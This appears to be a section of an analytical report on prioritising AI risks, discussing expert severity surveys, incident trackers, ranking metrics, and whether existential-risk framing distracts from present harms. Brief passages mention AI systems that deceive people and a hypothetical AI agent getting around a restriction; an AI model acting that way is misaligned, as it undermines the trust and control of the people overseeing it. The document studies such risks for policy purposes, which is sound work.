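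An organisation that uses a formula should test it before relying on the result. It can try several labels and weights, and report which places in the order stay the same. In the example, B's place above A is fairly secure, because it holds whether the government adds or multiplies and whichever label it uses for the top level. A overtakes B only when breadth counts for more than 1.5 times as much as the other axes. C can come first, second or last, so the government should decide its place by discussing the case itself.

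Even a secure order of priority doesn't determine how to spend money. Cox also showed that the categories in a risk matrix don't give enough information to allocate resources well, because they leave out what each remedy costs and how much it would achieve. Suppose fixing the dosing software would take a year and €10 million, while a clerk could restore the families' benefits this afternoon by changing one setting. The government should change the setting today, even if it has ranked the hospital's problem first.

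## Does adding the axes change which risks come first?

A direct test would have the same people rank the same AI risks twice, first without the axes and then with ratings for severity, breadth and irreversibility. The ranking without the axes has to come first because people who have just considered whether a harm can be undone can't forget it afterwards. People also change their minds between rankings for no particular reason, so a comparison group should rank the list twice without the axes. If the first group's order changed more than the comparison group's, the axes probably made the difference.

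None of the studies below tested this. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compared groups to find out which harms people think of. It sorted their answers into 17 of Shelby and colleagues' sub-types. In the control group, three sub-types made up 79% of the answers: harm to health or well-being, loss of services or benefits, and loss of privacy. The paper measures variety with Shannon entropy, which rises as answers spread over more categories. Entropy was 2.3 in the control group, 2.9 in a group that was given a story, and 3.7 in a group that also discussed the story. These values are equivalent to an even spread over about 5, 8 and 13 sub-types.

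Preparation can therefore change which harms people have in mind before they rank them. A test of whether the axes change the ranking would need to give everyone the same list of harms. Otherwise, researchers could mistake noticing more harms for weighing them differently.

### What 272 experts rated as most severe

The closest evidence on ranking is a survey by Saeri and colleagues, published in June 2026. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries and had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk. The team invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them took part. The other experts volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. The survey had three rounds, and 214 people completed all of them.

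Experts rated only the risk domains they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. These five domains had the highest average overall severity, on the scale from 1 to 5, if organisations and governments take no new precautions:

| Risk domain | Mean overall severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
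| Dangerous capabilities, such as AI systems that can deceive people or design weapons | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics, where a race leads developers to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks, where people use AI to cause mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 84 |
| Power centralization in the hands of those who own or control AI | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 80 |
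| False information that AI systems produce unintentionally | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 71 |

The first and fifth domains are only 0.05 of a level apart. The chances of catastrophe differ more, but their intervals overlap so much that 17.5% falls inside all five. The survey therefore gives better evidence that these domains belong near the top than for any order among them.

The order also depends on which figure one uses. Competitive dynamics ties with weapons for first on mean severity, but ranks fourth of the five on the chance of catastrophe. Someone who cares mainly about preventing the worst outcomes would therefore have reason to put weapons ahead of it.

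The order of risks also depends on what precautions are assumed. With cost-effective measures in place, experts lowered their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics to 7%, but their estimate for weapons and dangerous capabilities fell only to 12%. They put environmental harm at 12% and inequality and unemployment at 11%, though neither domain is in the table. A government that expects companies to take precautions might therefore rank these two domains higher than the table suggests, but it should treat the environmental estimate with caution because only 34 experts rated that domain.

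### Severity and concern

The survey also produced a ranking that didn't use the severity scale. Every expert saw all 24 domains and chose up to three that they were most concerned would cause harm over the next five years. If each expert had chosen three at random, about 12.5% of experts would have chosen each domain.

| Place | Domain | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
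| 2 | Power centralization | 23.5% |
| 3 | Disinformation and influence campaigns | 22.1% |
| Joint 4 | Loss of consensus reality, where people no longer agree on basic facts | 21.6% |
| Joint 4 | Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Weapons, power centralization and dangerous capabilities rank in the top five both among experts' concerns and by severity. But overreliance, which includes trusting AI too much and becoming emotionally dependent on it, ranks 8th among experts' concerns and 20th by severity.

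This looks like evidence that rating severity changes the order, at least below the top few places, but there are several other explanations. One is that different people produced the two lists. Only 111 experts said they knew enough about overreliance to rate it, while all 272 could choose it as a concern. The other 161 might have worried about it because of news stories about chatbots and teenagers, in which case the gap would come from who answered rather than from the scale. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may have seemed more important because they were prominent.

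The published data may make it possible to check this. If the files link each person's answers, someone could count how many of the experts who rated overreliance also chose it as a top concern. If those experts chose it as often as everyone else did, a difference in raters would be a poor explanation.

Overreliance may also have fallen from 8th to 20th because the scale had no column for psychological harm. An expert worried about people becoming dependent on chatbots could choose overreliance as a concern but had no obvious place to rate the distress. Overreliance might have ranked much higher if the scale had included such a column, so the fall doesn't show that the experts' first impression was wrong.

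The voting method, which gave each expert three votes, could also have affected the order. Three domains concern false or manipulative information, and an expert worried about all of them might have voted for one and used the other two votes elsewhere. Combining these domains would have given a different list. A domain that every expert considered the fourth most worrying would have received no votes.

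Self-selection is a more serious problem for the percentages than for the order. If worried volunteers rated every domain half a level too high, the order would stay the same. It would change if they were especially worried about some domains, such as weapons, and had ordinary views about others.

Even if the severity scale did cause the changes, the survey could not show which axis was responsible, because a single score combines the axes. Overreliance might rank low because experts expect mild harm to many people, or because they expect people to recover. The two explanations would need different responses, and separate ratings would distinguish them.

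A ranking for society as a whole can also be wrong for a particular organisation. The experts rated health care as highly vulnerable to overreliance, discrimination and loss of privacy. If a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI system, a patient can die, so a hospital has good reason to rank overreliance well above 20th.

### How to read a 10% chance of catastrophe

The survey found that 18 of the 24 domains had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. This finding is not much help in setting priorities, because putting all 18 first would prioritize three-quarters of the list.

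Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates for each domain to conclude that there is an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years. That figure assumes that the 18 domains are independent and that each has exactly a 10% chance. The researchers didn't ask about the combined chance, and one event could count in several domains. For instance, a terrorist attack with a biological weapon made using a dangerously capable AI system could count as a catastrophe in two of them.

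Forecasters in earlier tournaments gave much lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The survey's highest figure, 21.5%, is about 61 times the top of that range, even though it covers only one domain and the tournaments covered AI as a whole.

Much of this gap may come from different definitions of catastrophe. One tournament required 800 million deaths, while the survey required one million. A risk could also pass the survey's threshold without killing anyone if it caused losses of more than $100 billion in five years, or $20 billion a year. We therefore can't tell from these figures how much of the gap comes from the experts being more pessimistic.

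The experts' estimates are closer to forecasts that use lower thresholds. Saeri and colleagues say the estimates are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms, citing a question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. But a tenfold difference, such as that between a 20% and a 2% chance of catastrophe, could determine whether a government pays for a new safety agency or more benefit inspectors.

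If experts exaggerate the chance of every catastrophe by the same factor, the order of the catastrophes stays the same. But the comparison between catastrophes and everyday harms changes, because there is much less doubt about how often everyday harms occur.

### A ranking from 816 annotations

Vei and colleagues tested AI Harmonics on recorded incidents instead of forecasts. Its metric scores a category of harm by how high the affected groups come in a ranking the user supplies. The paper's abstract singles out political and physical harms for urgent action, although psychological harm scored the same as physical harm.

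Here are six of the nine categories. The last column follows from the metric's formula, where reversing the order of the groups changes any score to 1 minus that score.

| Harm category | Score | Range over every possible order of groups | Score with the order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political and economic | 0.85 | 0.13–0.86 | 0.15 |
| Physical | 0.73 | 0.13–0.86 | 0.27 |
| Psychological | 0.73 | 0.19–0.80 | 0.27 |
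| Human rights and civil liberties | 0.67 | 0.21–0.78 | 0.33 |
| Autonomy | 0.53 | 0.19–0.80 | 0.47 |
| Financial and business | 0.51 | 0.35–0.67 | 0.49 |

Ranking the affected groups changes the order that a simple count would suggest. Human rights harms had the largest counts in the data, with 40 annotations for vulnerable groups and 39 for users, but they come joint sixth of nine categories by score. Political and economic harms come first because they mostly affect the general public and the government, the two groups that Vei and colleagues placed at the top of their illustrative ranking.

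The result depends heavily on that ranking. Reversing it would move political and economic harms from first to last and financial harms from last to first, even with the same incidents.

Vei and colleagues nevertheless describe the order as robust. They swapped neighbouring groups, such as businesses and investors, up to five times and recalculated the scores. The new order had a rank correlation of at least 0.97 with the old one, where 1 means identical. But reversing a list of nine groups takes 36 such swaps, so five represent only a mild disagreement about how to rank the groups. The test shows that the result would change little if investors were placed above businesses, but it might change more if the general public were moved to or from the top.

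They also deleted up to 80% of the annotations at random. Political and economic harms stayed first, and financial and autonomy harms stayed last. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual incidents. But random deletion can't reveal a bias in which incidents people report, because a kind of harm that nobody reports is missing from the full data and from every smaller sample.

### Comparing incident counts with severity

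That bias matters when comparing incident counts with the experts' ratings. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that in the current version of its *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors account for more incidents than any other class of risk, and the vast majority of those incidents are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. In an older version, malicious actors were behind 35% of all incidents and 57% of those from 2025, and 329 of their 426 incidents were fraud or similar.

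The experts' order is very different. The tracker uses the same risk domains as the survey, so the two can be compared directly.

| Risk domain | Place by severity in the survey | Incidents in the older tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | Outside the top five | 329, about three-quarters of all those involving malicious actors |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Joint first | Very few cyberattacks in the last three years covered |
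| Dangerous capabilities | Joint first | Few, since nearly all system failures involved a lack of ability or reliability |
| Competitive dynamics | Joint first | Part of a class with at most three incidents in any year |
| Power centralization | Fourth | Part of the same class |

Four of the five domains that experts rated most severe therefore hardly appear in the records. This is the clearest sign that severity could change priorities, because an agency that ranked risks by the number of incidents would put fraud near the top and power centralization near the bottom. But the tracker counts past events, while the experts estimated the likelihood and severity of future harms, so some of the difference comes from looking ahead rather than from adding severity.

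A fairer comparison would rank the same incidents by number and then by severity. The tracker makes this partly possible because it also includes a severity rating for each incident. In another summary from the older version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories of harm almost doubled between 2023 and 2024. Over five years, malicious actors became responsible for a growing share of the incidents that caused moderate or severe harm in more than one category. Since the largest class of incidents was also becoming more common among the serious ones, counting only serious harm would not necessarily lower its rank.

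In another count, ranking by severity would move a relatively rare category of harm up the list. TechRound, a business news site, reports that Cybernews analysed the AI Incident Database and found 37 cases of violent or unsafe content in 2025. Cybernews called this the most severe category, and some cases involved chatbots giving dangerous advice about self-harm. However, Cybernews was judging the whole category, and one severe case can make a small category look much worse than a large one.

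Despite these problems, there are good reasons to start with recorded harm. Li and colleagues, who studied 499 incidents involving generative AI, argue that priorities should depend on how often a risk causes harm and on who suffers it. A company can learn from their findings, for example, that a warning on the user's screen would not have protected the people harmed in most of the incidents, because they were not the users. But Li and colleagues add that the incidents are probably not representative of how common each harm is.

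Scams, for example, are easier to report than gradual harms. The AI Incident Database's review of February to April (2026) says that deepfake scams were prominent in the news and therefore in the reports it received. It also describes a noticeable group of incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. A year with many agent incidents could mean that agents are causing more harm, that more people are using them, or that journalists have become interested in them.

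### Ranking events that have never happened

Even with better reporting, incident records can't include disasters that have never happened, so a ranking based on them puts those disasters last, however dangerous they are.

A record without a disaster is often only weak evidence that one is unlikely. Suppose a disaster has a 21.5% chance of happening in any five-year period, which is the highest figure in the expert survey. The chance of ten years without the disaster is then 62%. If the disaster had only a 0.35% chance in each five-year period, the chance of ten safe years would be 99%. The first risk is 61 times the second, yet ten safe years are only 1.6 times as likely under the second. Ten safe years should therefore make people only somewhat more confident that the risk is low.

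This calculation assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year. The abilities of AI systems have changed so quickly that a safe year long ago is weak evidence about the safety of the systems in use now.

Records can still help indirectly. If an AI agent gets around a restriction without hurting anyone, investigators can find out what stopped the incident from becoming worse. A rater could use their findings to estimate the chance of a serious case. The estimate would be a forecast, though, and people could reasonably disagree about how close the agent came to causing harm.

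A ranking that includes unprecedented disasters therefore has to combine evidence of different quality. It would be sensible to show which positions in the ranking depend on recorded harm and which depend on expert opinion, so that readers who distrust the forecasts could remove them and see how the order changes.

### Does attention to catastrophe displace present harms?

Rating catastrophic potential could move extreme risks up the list, and some critics think these risks draw attention away from people AI is already harming. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for action on actual risks instead. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a UK House of Lords committee thought that fears about human existence were exaggerated,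 though it didn't rule out a catastrophe. It thought these fears must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collect the critics' reasons:

- The computer scientist Timnit Gebru sees warnings of extinction as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies.
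- Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch would concentrate on known problems, such as biased data and the loss of privacy.
- The philosopher David Thorstad argues that companies use talk of existential risk to seem responsible while avoiding pressure over the harm they already cause.
- The *Nature* editorial adds that such talk encourages an international race to build AI, and lets a small group of technologists dominate the discussion.

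Swoboda and colleagues turn these reasons into a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, gives technology executives too much influence over policy, lets companies steer the discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems. The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from addressing today's harms.

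They ask in reply whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have increased both investment and worry. They add that more investment could pay for work on present problems as well as future ones. Executives signed a public statement about the risk of extinction, but so did many academics, politicians and others.

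This reply shows that the critics have not proved their case about investment. It is weaker against the simpler worry that time is limited. If a parliamentary committee has ten days for hearings on AI and spends eight on extinction, it has two left for benefit systems and hiring software, whatever happens to investment. The presence of other signatories also doesn't show that everyone had equal influence. A minister may listen more to the head of a large company than to an academic who signed the same letter.

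Critics also disagree about which victims of present harms are being neglected. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that both sides of the debate pay too little attention to poorer countries, and mentions earlier misinformation campaigns in Kenya. On this view, a government could shift its attention from extinction to present harms and still overlook most of the people who suffer them.

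### Testing whether headlines distract people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the critics' claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 3,000 split equally between the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

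Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated different outcomes, in the third experiment by whether AI could cause each one, how likely it was and how large its impact would be.

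| Effect of the existential-risk headlines | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI can cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | Up 0.28 | Up 0.25 |
| Belief that AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | Up 0.18 | Up 0.12, not significant after correction |
| Perceived likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Up 0.36, not significant after correction | No clear effect |
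| Perceived impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Down 0.42, almost significant after correction | No clear effect |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harm. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

The last row of the table is the best evidence for distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms lower. After a correction for testing many hypotheses, the result narrowly missed significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051 against the usual threshold of 0.05. The effect didn't appear in the larger third experiment, where the estimate was slightly positive, and that is a better reason to dismiss it than the p-value.

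These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. They are weaker evidence about priorities, because a participant could rate both kinds of risk highly, while a minister with a fixed budget can't increase spending on both. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants in the earlier experiments to rank outcomes, but they base their conclusion on the separate ratings.

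The experiments also measured ordinary people's views straight after reading, whereas the critics are mostly worried about legislators, companies and funders over several years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the findings count against a simple form of distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible, which could happen even if the public's worries stayed the same.

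Some work serves both aims. Li and colleagues concentrate on existing risks partly because these can build up into more severe harm, for example to democracy. Making it harder to fake a politician's voice would protect the politician now and might help prevent a slow loss of trust in elections. The aims compete more directly when a measure serves only one, such as compensation for wrongly accused parents or research on how to shut down a future AI system.

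### From a new order to new spending or rules

Ranking the risks differently doesn't necessarily change spending, which also depends on what each remedy costs and how well it works. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask their experts about cost or effectiveness.

It is also harder than it seems to tell whether new spending has displaced old spending. Suppose a regulator spends €6 million of its €10 million budget on present harms. After it starts rating catastrophic potential, the government raises its budget to €15 million, and the regulator spends €7 million on present harms. That is €1 million more than before, but the share of the budget spent on present harms has fallen from 60% to about 47%.

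| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | €10 million | €15 million |
| Spending on present harms | €6 million | €7 million |
| Share for present harms | 60% | 47% |

Present harms receive a smaller share of the regulator's money but €1 million more in total. Whether they have gained or lost depends on what the government would have done otherwise. If it would have given the regulator the extra €5 million anyway, present harms might have received €3 million of it at the old share, so they have lost €2 million. If it provided the money only because it was worried about catastrophe, they have gained €1 million.

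Legislators in some places already use the size of a harm to decide what companies must do. TIME reported in January 2026 that reporting rules in the EU and California cover only the most serious incidents. California passed its law in 2025, before Saeri and colleagues published their results, so their ranking can't have caused it.

Such thresholds could draw attention away from smaller harms even if nobody intends it, because regulators would still learn about small frauds mainly from journalists and volunteers. But a law can contain different rules for different harms. The EU AI Act, for example, covers both individual high-risk uses of AI and the systemic risks of the most capable models.

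Researchers could test whether the axes themselves change spending or rules by comparing agencies that adopt them with similar agencies that don't, using data that starts several years before the change. They would need to record budgets, staff and inspections for each kind of harm as well as the official order of priority, because an agency might move weapons to the top of its list but still send all its inspectors to check benefit systems.
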